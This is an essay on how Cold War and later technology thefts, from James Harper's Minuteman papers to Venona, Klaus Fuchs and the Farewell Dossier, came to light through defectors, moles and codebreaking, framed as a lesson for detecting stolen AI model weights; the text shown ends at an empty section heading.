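# How defectors, moles and leaks exposed past technology theft, and what this means for stolen AI weights

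## Why the evidence of a theft often lies with the thief

Technology espionage is the secret copying or taking of technical knowledge, such as weapon designs, manufacturing processes or computer code, usually by one state from another's firms and laboratories. Several of the largest known cases came to light only when evidence came out of the organisation that stole the technology. In June 1980, for example, the American engineer James Harper flew to Warsaw and gave Polish intelligence photocopies about research on protecting the Minuteman, the main American land-based nuclear missile, from a Soviet attack. The Poles showed them to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service. The CIA learned of the sale from a Polish intelligence officer who was secretly working for the Americans, as Time's *The FBI cracks a case of missile secrets* recounts.

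### Nothing goes missing

The owner of a stolen car can see that it is gone, but copying a document leaves the original in place. On nights and weekends, Harper got into the office of his future wife, a secretary at a Silicon Valley defence contractor. He photocopied the contractor's papers in her apartment and sold the copies. Field points out in an article on the law of copied documents that the owner of a duplicated document, unlike the owner of a stolen object, may keep the original and still lose control of its contents. Field wrote the article in response to the trial of the pope's butler, whose lawyer argued unsuccessfully that taking only photocopies should not be a crime.

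American courts have found the distinction awkward. On his last afternoon at the bank Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of code from its high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The court reasoned that the federal law on stolen property covers "goods", and that Aleynikov had neither taken physical control of anything nor deprived Goldman of its use. It relied partly on its own 1966 opinion, which suggested that the law would probably not apply to someone who memorised a secret formula and wrote it down only after crossing a state line.

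Congress responded to the ruling with the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012, according to Constangy's *Client Bulletin #602*. New York already had a 1967 statute that covered copying secret blueprints and leaving the originals in place. Willkie's *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case* (2018) describes how the state's highest court upheld the statute's use against Aleynikov in 2018. The law can therefore treat copying as theft, but this doesn't help owners notice it, because the originals are still where they left them.

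Model weights are a secret of the same kind. They are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. After a theft, the developer's own copy still works as before.

### Two places to look

If the original is still there, evidence of the copying has to come from somewhere else, and there are two places where it can arise. One is the victim's side. The other is the thief's side, meaning the state or organisation that ends up with the copy. (The person who does the copying often works for the victim, or is married to someone who does, and so can leave traces in both.)

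The victim may have access logs, which record who opened which room or file. Aleynikov evidently worried about this kind of trace, since he deleted his encryption program and command history after the upload. The FBI still arrested him four weeks later. The people around a spy may also have evidence. Nobody at work reported John Walker, who ran a family spy ring for the Soviet Union, but his former wife told the FBI. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the KGB, paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning $62,000 a year. Both examples come from *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying. Sometimes a copied product also turns up in public.

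Most evidence on the victim's side is weak because it has innocent explanations. An employee with a clearance who opens a secret file is usually doing the job, and one who suddenly has money may have inherited it. In the early 1970s a few American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology according to a master plan. One of them was Gus Weiss, who later served on the National Security Council staff. Weiss recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that when they asked the officials in charge of intelligence priorities for help, the answers included "no evidence" and "no sources". He replied that a lack of evidence did not make the suspicion false. He was right, but that gave nobody much to act on. Documentation came only in 1981, through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel.

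Evidence builds up on the thief's side because a stolen secret is of little use until somebody has ordered, read, assessed and paid for it. In Harper's case, the Poles had part of a KGB "shopping list" to work from. The stolen papers had got wet in hiding, so Polish technicians spent a night separating the pages. Twenty KGB specialists then flew in from Moscow to assess them. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, signed a commendation for the officers involved, and Harper came back in September for an envelope containing $100,000 in $100 bills. Nearly every step added people who knew about the theft, and several produced paperwork. After delivery, Soviet defence ministries also had to report regularly to a central commission on their progress in building the stolen technology into weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*.

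Any of those people might talk. The Brush Pass' *On the Mystery of “Caribou,” the CIA’s Secret Agent in Polish Intelligence* names the CIA's source in Warsaw as Jerzy Korycinski, who worked in the same science and technology unit as the officer who ran Harper. Korycinski was an agent in place, or mole, meaning a person who secretly reports to another state while still working inside an organisation. In August 1983 he disappeared with his family from a posting in Sweden and resurfaced in the United States. That made him a defector, a person who leaves a state or its intelligence service and tells another state what they know.

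A well-placed person on the thief's side can also see more than any single victim. Vetrov's job was to evaluate what the KGB's technology collectors brought in, which Weiss calls an ideal position for a source. A company checking its logs could at best have discovered the thefts from that company.

A defector, a mole or some other friendly source in the foreign service gave away about half of the arrested spies who had held a US security clearance, according to *Treason 101*, an American guide to how spies are caught. Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping other states' spying, also catches spies from the victim's side, often early. By the same guide's count, 26% of the cleared Americans arrested over a 20-year period had not yet done any damage. Many of those caught early were clumsy. At least 16 of the spies in Taylor and Snow's list were would-be walk-ins, people who offer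 information to a foreign service without having been recruited. They telephoned or visited the Soviet embassy, and the FBI intercepted them and bought the secrets itself.

These figures describe only people who were caught. Taylor and Snow say that undetected traitors are missing from their list, and they worry that a spy with good technique might be very hard to catch. I therefore can't treat "half" as a general rate for all theft. I infer only that monitoring at home works best against beginners, and that the other side's people and papers matter more against a spy who has survived the first attempts.

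### A theft visible from the product

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is the best example of a theft that came to light without an inside source. In 1944 three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the war, landed at Vladivostok after missions against Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. The US government knew where its aircraft were but, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, didn't press the matter for the sake of the alliance and even asked the returning airmen to say nothing. Keeping the bombers was legal under international law, so "theft" describes the copying of the design better than the taking of the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one of the three apart, recorded about 105,000 parts and divided the work among more than 900 factories and institutes.

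Hints that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29 reached the West while the work was under way. In 1946 the Soviet government tried to buy wheels, tyres and brakes for the bomber, and that November a German newspaper reported the copying. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* says most aviation experts dismissed the report because they thought Soviet industry was too backward to copy the plane.

An air show near Moscow on 3 August 1947 changed their minds. Three large bombers flew over, and the Western observers took them for the three missing B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft of the same shape appeared, an airliner version called the Tu-70. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) also says the airliner forced observers to accept that the Soviets were building their own. Tupolev's engineers had made the Tu-70 partly out of the B-29 they had dismantled, including its wings and tail.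 The observers' inference still held, because four sets of wings were in the air and only three B-29s had landed intact.

The fly-past was hard to dispute as evidence, and it came a little over two years after Stalin's order. But this copy was unusually easy to detect, because a heavy bomber is enormous, has a recognisable shape and must fly outdoors, and the Soviet leadership wanted foreigners to see this one. A manufacturing process or a study of missile defences has none of these properties. The fly-past also revealed very little beyond the copy's existence. It could not show that Soviet intelligence had been collecting B-29 manuals, photographs and stolen technical material before any of the aircraft landed. Much of what historians know about the inside of the project comes from someone on the copying side, Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked beside Tupolev. His account began to circulate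 in the Soviet underground press in the early 1970s.

### From theft to disclosure

"The spy was exposed" can mean several different things, and cases often stall between one and the next. It helps to separate six steps. Harper's case went through all of them:

1. **Theft.** Harper copied the papers and delivered them in Warsaw on 5 June 1980.
2. **Record.** Polish and Soviet officers assessed the papers, paid for them and commended one another, which left documents and witnesses.
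3. **Exposure.** Korycinski told the Americans that Polish intelligence had bought Minuteman secrets from "an American businessman". They now had solid evidence of a theft, but no name.
4. **Identification.** In September 1981 a lawyer approached the CIA for an anonymous client who wanted immunity in exchange for becoming a double agent. The client was Harper. His answers to the CIA's questions matched the mole's account, and the FBI worked out who he was.
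5. **Proof.** Agents tapped Harper's telephone and heard him boast about his money. When they arrested him in October 1983 they also recovered government documents from his apartment, as Taylor (1983) reported in a local newspaper.
6. **Disclosure.** The public learned of the case that same week, from the FBI's court filing.

The fifth step was less certain than it looked. Prosecutors had expected Korycinski to testify in his own name and considered his testimony critical. The CIA then broke its promise to co-operate, according to The Brush Pass, and the prosecutors hurried to get a guilty plea from Harper, who never learned how worried they were. Even after investigators identify a spy, they can need a long time to gather enough evidence to prove the case in court. The FBI identified Ames in March 1993 and spent nearly a year assembling a case before arresting him.

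The exposure lag is the time from the first theft to the day the victim's side first gets solid evidence of it. The disclosure lag is the time from that day to the day the public learns of the theft. Exposure depends on sources, codebreakers and a good deal of luck, whereas a government often decides when to disclose the theft and may have reasons to wait.

### Codebreaking, and spies already under suspicion

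People often tell this history as a series of human informants unmasking spies whom nobody had suspected. Both halves of that are too simple.

Venona, the American project behind some of the most famous exposures, relied mainly on codebreaking rather than a human source. NSA's *VENONA* explains that American cable companies had been collecting enciphered Soviet messages for the US Army since 1939, and that from 1943 analysts slowly worked out how to read a small share of them. Even a readable message might not identify anyone, because Soviet officers referred to each spy by a cover name, a false name used in messages and files. The American courier Elizabeth Bentley, for instance, was GOOD GIRL. Some cover names occur only once or twice, and analysts never matched them to a person. Secrecy also kept the decrypts out of court, so investigators had to find other proof. According to The National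 Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, their only other proof against the physicist Klaus Fuchs was his own confession.

The case of Melita Norwood shows how long suspicion can precede firmer evidence. Norwood worked for a British metals research association and spied for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, described the case in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1999). Officials had concerns about her in 1945 but still allowed her access to secret papers. They revoked her clearance in 1951. In the 1960s the Security Service, Britain's domestic counterintelligence agency, investigated at length and concluded that she had been a spy, but it had no evidence it could use in court. Confirmation came in 1992 from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had spent years secretly taking notes from the agency's files. His notes were not original documents, and the Security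 Service decided that they could not support a prosecution on their own. It also wanted to keep them secret while it and its allies followed up leads to more recent spies. The public learned about Norwood in September 1999.

A case like this makes the exposure lag harder to measure than the definition suggests. Dating Norwood's exposure to the conclusion reached in the 1960s, rather than to Mitrokhin's notes, shortens the lag by about 25 years. Suspicion alone should not count as exposure, or nearly every spy with a wary colleague would seem to have been discovered promptly. But an intelligence service can be sure of its conclusion long before it has evidence it can present.

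In the Venona, Mitrokhin and Korycinski cases, the decisive evidence originated with the intelligence services that had obtained the secrets. Soviet officers wrote the Venona cables, KGB staff compiled the files that Mitrokhin copied, and Korycinski knew about the Minuteman papers because colleagues in Warsaw had bought them. The Americans had held the cables for years before they could read them.

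## Decrypted cables: Venona and Klaus Fuchs

The Venona programme began in February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. British analysts had joined by 1948, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had inherited the work, closed the programme in October 1980. Venona's most famous success was exposing Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb and passed what he knew to Soviet intelligence.

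Gene Grabeel, who had given up school teaching a few weeks earlier, started the programme with an army lieutenant who knew Russian. Benson (1995), whose internal NSA history draws on interviews with both, found that nobody had told Grabeel how to begin. The two had several filing cabinets of unsorted telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. By sorting them, the codebreakers worked out that five groups were using the Soviet lines: trade officials, diplomats, the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence) and naval intelligence. "KGB" is the usual shorthand for Soviet foreign intelligence, which had other names in the 1940s.

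### A codebook and a one-time pad

Soviet clerks protected each telegram twice, as NSA explains. They first replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook, in which 0950 might stand for "battleship". Then they hid those numbers with a one-time pad, a stack of pages of random digits. Only the sender and the recipient were supposed to have copies of each page, and they were supposed to use it for only one message.

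The clerk added the digits on the page, called the key, to the digits of the coded message one at a time without carrying, so that 7 plus 8 gives 5 rather than 15. The recipient subtracted the same digits and looked up the result in the codebook. If nobody reuses the page, the cipher is unbreakable. Someone who intercepts 79135 can't rule out any code number, because each one has exactly one key that would turn it into 79135, and every key is equally likely.

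The protection fails when two messages share a page. Here are two made-up code numbers under the same key:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Code number | 12345 | 54321 |
| Key from the pad | 67890 | 67890 |
| Number sent | 79135 | 11111 |

A codebreaker sees only the bottom row. Subtracting 11111 from 79135, digit by digit and without borrowing, gives 68024. Subtracting 54321 from 12345 in the same way also gives 68024. The key has dropped out:

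(12345 + key) − (54321 + key) = 12345 − 54321 = 68024

The codebreaker still knows only the difference between the two messages, but can now use it to test guesses. Suppose 12345 stands for a phrase that often opens telegrams. If message A begins with it, message B must have 12345 − 68024 = 54321 in the same place. The guess looks better if 54321 is also a common code number, and is probably wrong if that number has never turned up anywhere else. One pair of numbers proves little, but a long overlap lets the codebreaker repeat the test many times.

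The work was still slow. More messages on the same page would have made it much easier, but Lieutenant Ferdinand Coudert, who ran the Russian unit in 1943, reported that his staff had never found more than two.

### Finding the duplicate pages

In October 1943 the codebreakers, who did not yet know that any pages had duplicates, used punched-card machines to compare the first and last five number groups of 10,000 trade telegrams. Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, probably started the search, according to Benson. The comparison turned up pairs of messages that had to share a key.

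The trade telegrams were mostly about American wartime supplies, and their contents had no intelligence value by the time anyone could read them. But some pages in the trade pads were duplicated in the KGB's pads, so a trade telegram could provide the second message needed to attack a KGB message encrypted with the same page.

In November 1944, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that Soviet clerks were sending one group of the key unencrypted in each message. This also helped with the matching, because if the same group appeared in the right position in two messages, both had used the same key page. NSA's *VENONA An Overview* puts the number of duplicate pages at about 35,000.

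It is uncertain why anyone made the duplicate pages. The NSA historian David Hatch suspects wartime pressure as German armies approached Moscow. O'Sullivan, in *Das amerikanische Venona-Projekt*, reports that the former Soviet intelligence officer Yuri Modin blamed a cipher clerk at the Washington embassy, who used a pad twice after running out in 1942. The pattern of matches fits a production error better. Coudert's staff found many matches between telegrams from Washington and telegrams from Portland, whereas one clerk's mistake would have left matches within a single embassy's traffic. A production error also explains why the clerks didn't notice, since each could follow the rules and still use a page that had a duplicate elsewhere.

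### Rebuilding the codebook

After removing the key, the codebreakers still had code numbers whose meanings they did not know. NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough* describes how the linguist Meredith Gardner worked out those meanings. The KGB's codebook had 10,000 entries. By the summer of 1946, Gardner's colleagues had recovered about 2,000 of the numbers, though they were unsure of half of them, and knew the meanings of about 20.

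When KGB officers quoted English, clerks had to spell it out, and the predictable spelling helped Gardner start decoding the messages. On 31 July 1946 he read one phrase as "Defense will not win wars". In November he proposed meanings for another 86 numbers, and 82 were right. By mid-December he could read a passage about Roosevelt's chances in the 1944 election. On 20 December he broke a message from December 1944 that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb, including Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi. Within a few years Gardner and his colleagues had assigned meanings to more than 8,400 of the 10,000 numbers.

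A half-burnt Soviet codebook from Finland can't explain Gardner's success, though some early books credit it with the breakthrough. German forces obtained it from a Soviet consulate in June 1941, and the KGB didn't introduce the book that Gardner reconstructed until late 1943. The Finnish find was the previous edition, which helped with messages from 1942 and 1943, but only after analysts recognised what it was in 1953. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a long critical review of the literature, collects such contradictions and calls the official accounts unreliable. The criticism is partly fair. Hatch, for example, places the discovery of the reused pages after the war, while Benson cites weekly reports from October 1943, which are better evidence.

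### How much they could read

Summaries of Venona often give the share of KGB traffic read as 1.8% for 1942, 15% for 1943, 49% for 1944 and 1.5% for 1945. NSA's figures for 1942 to 1944 cover telegrams from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, but its 1945 figure covers telegrams from Washington, so the numbers are not a single series that collapses in 1945.

| Telegrams to Moscow from | Year | Sent | Read |
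|---|---|---|---|
| KGB, New York | 1940 | about 335 | none |
| KGB, New York | 1942 | nearly 1,300 | 23 (1.8%) |
| KGB, New York | 1943 | just over 1,300 | over 200 (15%) |
| KGB, New York | 1944 | – | 49% |
| KGB, Washington | 1945 | about 2,400 | 36 (1.5%) |
| Naval intelligence, Washington | 1943 | about 400 | about 200 (50%) |

The 2,400 is calculated from the other two figures in its row. "Read" means only that analysts recovered enough of a message to translate it, often with long gaps.

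How many New York messages analysts could read depended mainly on how many duplicate pages the clerks happened to use. The clerks used very few in 1942, more in 1943 and more again in 1944. The 36 Washington telegrams all come from March and June 1945. Hatch of the NSA estimates that over the whole period analysts read about 2,000 of 8,000 KGB messages and 500 of 7,000 from military intelligence.

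### REST becomes Klaus Fuchs

Even readable telegrams referred to people by cover names. Some were easy to identify. KAPITAN was obviously President Roosevelt, and a telegram occasionally gave both the real name and the cover name, as with the physicist Theodore Hall. Most took detective work. From October 1948, the FBI agent Robert Lamphere received Gardner's translations, looked for people who fitted them, and sent back findings that helped Gardner fill in more of the text.

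Fuchs's move to the United States helped the codebreakers. He came to New York with a group of British scientists in December 1943 and left for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, the following August. The KGB's New York office reported on him, and its messages are the best covered of the whole programme. Had he stayed in Britain, the codebreakers would have had much less to work with, because few KGB messages for London are readable and most of those date from September 1945.

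Fuchs had begun spying in Britain. According to the Soviet officer Alexander Feklisov, whom O'Sullivan cites, Fuchs told a fellow German exile, Jürgen Kuczynski, about his atomic research. Kuczynski told the Soviet ambassador, who had a military attaché make contact. A GRU telegram from London, dated 10 August 1941, mentions Fuchs and early work on the bomb. Analysts could not decrypt GRU messages until after 1952, when Fuchs was already in prison.

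In the New York telegrams he was REST and later CHARLES. The clues were of three kinds:

- **Papers.** In June 1944 New York told Moscow that REST had delivered part of a technical report on the diffusion method of separating uranium. Fuchs had written a report that matched.
- **Postings.** REST had expected to return to England but turned up instead at "Camp No. 2", the KGB's name for Los Alamos. Fuchs had made the same move.
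- **Family.** The KGB's courier learned of the move from REST's sister, who lived in the United States. Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts.

Several British scientists were working on diffusion in New York, so any one of these clues might have fitted somebody else, but together they pointed to Fuchs. Benson dates the identification to 25 August 1949, an exposure lag of eight years from the London telegram.

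By then Fuchs was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 (the Security Service) watched him for months without catching him in contact with a Soviet officer. Because the telegrams had to stay secret, MI5 needed him to confess. Fuchs had told Harwell's security officer that his father was taking a university post in East Germany, which gave MI5 an excuse to talk to him. William Skardon, its interrogator, first questioned him on 21 December 1949, and Fuchs denied spying. He confessed on 24 January 1950 and signed a statement three days later. He pleaded guilty on 1 March and was sentenced to 14 years in prison, the maximum for giving secrets to a country that was not an enemy.

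### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs knew his American courier only as "Raymond". The FBI suspected Harry Gold, a chemist in Philadelphia whom it had questioned three years earlier about another case. Gold claimed he had never been out west. On 22 May 1950 agents searching his home found a map of Santa Fe, the city nearest Los Alamos, and he confessed.

Gold then described a soldier in New Mexico who had given him information about the bomb. This led the FBI to David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, who confessed on 15 June and named his brother-in-law, the engineer Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested Rosenberg in July and his wife Ethel in August. In 1951 a jury convicted both of conspiracy to commit espionage, and they died in the electric chair in 1953.

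The telegrams alone were not enough to identify Julius Rosenberg. OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a US Energy Department history, gives him as an example of an easy identification, because New York had told Moscow that the wife of the agent ANTENNA (whom the KGB later renamed LIBERAL) was called Ethel. But Gardner had written a report about this wife by August 1948, and in late 1949 the head of the Russian section still listed Joel Barr, another engineer in Rosenberg's circle, as a possible match. On 23 June 1950 Lamphere sent Gardner a long study of cover names in which ANTENNA was unidentified. Four days later Lamphere added a page stating that ANTENNA was probably Rosenberg.

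Greenglass named Rosenberg after the late-1949 list and only twelve days before Lamphere's update. The confessions seem to have supplied the name, and the telegrams then confirmed it. Benson credits Venona with the original leads. That is fair for the chain as a whole, which began with REST, but it makes the matching of ANTENNA sound simpler than it was.

A mistranslation may have contributed to the delay. Gardner had a telegram from May 1944 that seemed to describe ANTENNA, but he couldn't read its first 24 number groups. When analysts recovered them, they found that the telegram described a friend whom ANTENNA wanted to recruit. Arlington Hall issued the corrected translation on 27 June 1950, the same day as Lamphere's update.

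### What the codebreakers missed

Most of the traffic stayed unreadable. Codebreakers never read any KGB messages from Los Angeles, or any of the roughly 125 that the San Francisco office sent in 1941 and 1942. They also never broke a separate cipher that the GRU had in Washington, presumably for its spying. The readable San Francisco telegrams contain almost nothing about atomic espionage, although NSA accepts from other sources that it was happening there. A suspected spy's absence from the Venona decrypts is therefore very weak evidence that the person wasn't a spy.

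Some messages were lost before anyone could try to decrypt them. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, recalled in 1979 that his organisation had a room full of unsorted Soviet telegrams and threw them all away. It is unclear when this happened. Britain had officially stopped working on Soviet ciphers after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and nobody expected the old traffic to be useful.

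Even a complete set of telegrams would have left out much of what the spies stole. Documents were too long to send by cable, so couriers carried photographs of them to Moscow. In one telegram, the New York station reported having 56 rolls of film from a single agent. Investigators could tell from this that a large theft had happened, but not what was on the film.

Many cover names also remained unidentified. Lamphere's June 1950 study listed 64 with at least a tentative identification and 206, about three in four, without. Later work reduced the number of unidentified names, sometimes with evidence from outside the telegrams. PERS, a source on the bomb project, was not publicly identified until 2009, when *Spies*, by the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the Russian journalist Alexander Vassiliev, named him as the engineer Russell McNutt. The evidence came from notes Vassiliev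 had taken from KGB files.

Most of Venona's success depended on a mistake by whoever produced the pads. The mistake made messages sent between the United States and Moscow from about 1942 to 1946 vulnerable, but even the best codebreakers could do almost nothing with earlier or later ones. Analysts also read GRU telegrams sent between London and Moscow in 1940 and 1941, when the London office was using an emergency version of the cipher, and from 1945 to 1947. Between Moscow and Canberra, faulty pads stayed in use until 1948, and analysts read some messages soon after the KGB sent them. On every other line, the messages were old by the time analysts worked on them. In 1948, for example, they were working on telegrams from 1944.

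### Disputed names

Analysts had to infer which real person a cover name referred to, and some matches have proved wrong. In one translation, they identified BUMBLE-BEE as David Greenglass, but someone later corrected this by hand to the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann. Benson's history opens with a warning that a name in the messages is not certain proof of spying, since some of the people mentioned were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned.

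The longest argument is about Alger Hiss, a State Department official who went to prison for perjury after denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet spy ring. In a telegram of March 1945, the KGB's Washington office reported on ALES, who had worked for the GRU since 1935 and had gone on to Moscow after the Yalta conference, as Hiss had. NSA's public history describes Hiss as "probably" ALES, while Benson's internal version uses the word "undoubtedly".

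In 2007 the historian Kai Bird and the researcher Svetlana Chervonnaya proposed that ALES was Wilder Foote, another member of the Yalta delegation. They pointed to a KGB report that placed ALES in Mexico City in early March 1945, when Hiss was already back in Washington. The historian Eduard Mark, along with Haynes and Klehr, replied that the KGB officer may not have known that Hiss had returned, and that Foote, who spent much of the 1930s running newspapers in Vermont, was an unlikely GRU agent. Their answer seems stronger, because it requires only that one officer's information was a few days out of date, but the match between Hiss and ALES is still best described as probable.

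The disagreement about Ethel Rosenberg is over what she did. Soviet intelligence in New York reported in a November 1944 telegram that she knew about her husband's work but that, because of her delicate health, she "does not work". Her defenders take this to mean that she was not a spy. Others think "work" refers to an ordinary job, and add that a person can join a conspiracy without stealing anything. The sentence supports either reading, so Hatch's statement that the government "knew full well" that both were guilty is too confident if it rests on this telegram.

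There is less reason to doubt the telegrams themselves. O'Sullivan notes that the historian Allen Weinstein and Vassiliev, who had access to Soviet intelligence files in Moscow in the 1990s, found more than forty of the same messages there. These matches confirm that the codebreakers were reading real KGB traffic, but they don't establish who every cover name referred to.

### How Moscow found out

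Elizabeth Bentley, the courier who went to the FBI in 1945, said that the KGB had picked up limited information about the programme in 1944. The KGB soon had a much better source in William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist who had reportedly worked for it since 1934. He joined Arlington Hall in the autumn of 1944 and was in the Russian section by early 1945.

Weisband's job was to help anyone with a language problem, so he could go almost anywhere in the section. He asked the section chief's secretary to show him anything interesting she received. Gardner remembered Weisband looking over his shoulder as he worked on the list of atomic scientists. If Weisband reported what he saw, Moscow could have known about the breakthrough almost as soon as it happened. Given what is now known about Weisband, OSTI is almost certainly too late in dating Moscow's knowledge to 1949, when Kim Philby,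 a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, took up a post in Washington. Philby visited Arlington Hall and received summaries of the translations as part of his official duties.

The KGB knew about Venona, but changing its ciphers could not protect the old telegrams, because the Americans already had copies. It could still warn the agents who were in danger. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat whom the KGB called HOMER, appears in six of the 36 readable Washington telegrams from 1945. Philby followed the hunt for HOMER from the inside, and in May 1951 Maclean fled to the Soviet Union with Guy Burgess, another British diplomat and Soviet agent, before MI5 could question him.

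Weisband may have done more damage outside Venona. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed several military ciphers that the Americans had been reading or were close to reading. Weisband certainly had the access, and Benson thinks he had a part in this. But a US Navy study that October found no clear evidence of a leak and concluded that the changes were reasonable security measures.

Venona eventually led to Weisband. In 1949 analysts found a KGB agent called NIK in the telegrams, and the FBI traced him to Amadeo Sabatini, a former miner who had fought in the Spanish Civil War. Sabatini admitted collecting secrets from Jones York, who worked for an aircraft company in California. In April 1950 York told the FBI about an earlier contact named Bill, who had proved his identity with the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York identified Weisband as Bill from a picture. Weisband denied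 everything, served a year in prison for contempt of court, and never stood trial for espionage.

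## A source inside the collecting service: Vetrov and the Farewell Dossier

The Venona telegrams did not show who in Moscow had requested the documents that couriers brought back on film. In 1981 French counterintelligence gained a source inside the KGB directorate that received such material. Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer in Directorate T, which collected foreign science and technology. The French code-named him Farewell and called the KGB papers he photographed the Farewell Dossier.

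### How Soviet industry placed its orders

The Soviet leadership created Directorate T in 1970 to narrow a technological gap. Soviet science was strong, as Weiss acknowledges, but factories struggled to turn laboratory results into reliable products, and the country was more than ten years behind in computers and microelectronics. The directorate's officers abroad formed a network called Line X.

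*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, puts the directorate at about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Most Line X officers had trained as scientists, and they typically posed as science attachés or trade officials. The white paper does not name its sources, but it probably draws heavily on Vetrov's documents, because its figures for the late 1970s and early 1980s are of the kind he supplied.

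Soviet design bureaus in 12 industries asked for particular Western documents or devices. The Military-Industrial Commission, which brought together the heads of the main defence ministries, turned these requests into lists of "requirements". An entry typically recorded who wanted the item, how much the state would pay and which organisation should obtain it, and sometimes where to look. In the mid-1970s, for example, the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted technical documents for three models of the IBM 370 computer. The commission gave the job to the KGB and named IBM as the source. Soviet engineers modelled their Ryad computers on the IBM 370.

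Documents could be worth as much as equipment. The commission approved more than 50,000 roubles (about $140,000) for papers on the US space shuttle's control system and more than 200,000 roubles (about $560,000) for research on missile defence, the subject of the papers that James Harper sold in Warsaw. In total, it set aside about half a billion roubles a year.

Besides the KGB, the commission used the GRU, the East European intelligence services, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and several scientific bodies as collectors. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that arrived each year were unclassified, and some came from conferences or public databases. But the Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 90% of the acquisitions that Soviet assessors considered most significant.

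The ministries evaluated the material they received, and the commission used their assessments to compile a yearly report. The report gave totals for the documents and equipment received, the requirements met and the roubles saved. The commission sent it to the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies to the headquarters of the collecting organisations.

Vetrov evaluated the material that Line X sent home, so he knew much more about the collection effort than most of his colleagues. A Line X officer in Paris knew about his own agents, and an engineer in a design bureau knew which foreign manuals he had received. Vetrov saw material from posts around the world and summaries of what the directorate had wanted, obtained and failed to obtain. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) adds that many of the technical reports still showed when and where they had been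 taken, which helped investigators work out who had leaked them.

### Clues before 1981

During détente, the relaxation of US–Soviet relations in the 1970s, Soviet specialists visited American companies and laboratories in large numbers. Weiss found some of these visits suspicious. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another group obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

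Soviet purchases were suspicious too. In 1973 the Soviet Union offered to buy 50 aircraft from Lockheed if the company built it an "aircraft city", and made Boeing a similar offer. Weiss thought the aim was to extract technical data from the two companies as they competed. In another case the Commerce Department discovered that a dummy company was about to ship an embargoed computer. Officials intercepted the container and replaced the computer with sandbags.

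None of this proved that a central programme existed, and the watch-company manoeuvre was even legal. Weiss describes the visitors as Line X officers, but he was writing in 1996, when he already knew about the dossier. Officials answered Weiss with "no evidence" and "no sources" because American intelligence had not looked. In the early 1970s it had no formal instruction to collect information on technology theft, and few if any sources.

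Some people looked for technology theft anyway. Oleson retells a story in which Helene Boatner telephoned Weiss to ask if he knew about a visiting computer delegation, and said she would lose her job if her managers found out about the call. Days later, a friend told Weiss that Soviet computer scientists had just toured the friend's California factory and asked many technical questions. With Boatner's help, Weiss brought together about 30 scientists, engineers and analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies who shared his concern.

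American officials knew somewhat more by the late 1970s. Under President Carter, the CIA reported that Western computers were ending up in the Soviet defence industry, and assigned staff to investigate. But Carter's main study of technology transfer barely touched on espionage. Oleson quotes a later count of at least 77 agents and 42 "trusted contacts" working for Directorate T inside American companies and laboratories by 1975. Nothing in Weiss's account suggests that American officials knew of a network on that scale.

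### An offer from Moscow

Vetrov had worked in Paris from 1965 to 1970, buying or stealing technology for the Soviet military. In the summer of 1970 he got drunk and crashed his car. Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, helped him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Prévost had ties to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service. Ten years later, back in Moscow and disillusioned with Soviet life, Vetrov contacted Prévost and offered to spy for the DST.

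The DST was a strange choice, since it had little capacity to run an agent in Moscow and was not supposed to work abroad. But Vetrov believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. He handed over the first documents in March 1981, according to *Farewell* (2021), an announcement from AASSDN, a French intelligence veterans' association. His first contact was a French businessman. Vetrov later swapped shopping baskets in a Moscow market with the wife of a French military attaché. Oleson says the CIA supplied a pen that Vetrov could use to photograph documents secretly.

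Vetrov never asked for money or for a new life in the West. Weiss attributes his motives to ideology, while one DST officer thought Vetrov also resented the KGB for failing to promote him.

At a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, the French president, François Mitterrand, told President Reagan about the source, and the French then passed the material to the CIA. By then Directorate T had been operating for eleven years.

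### What the documents revealed

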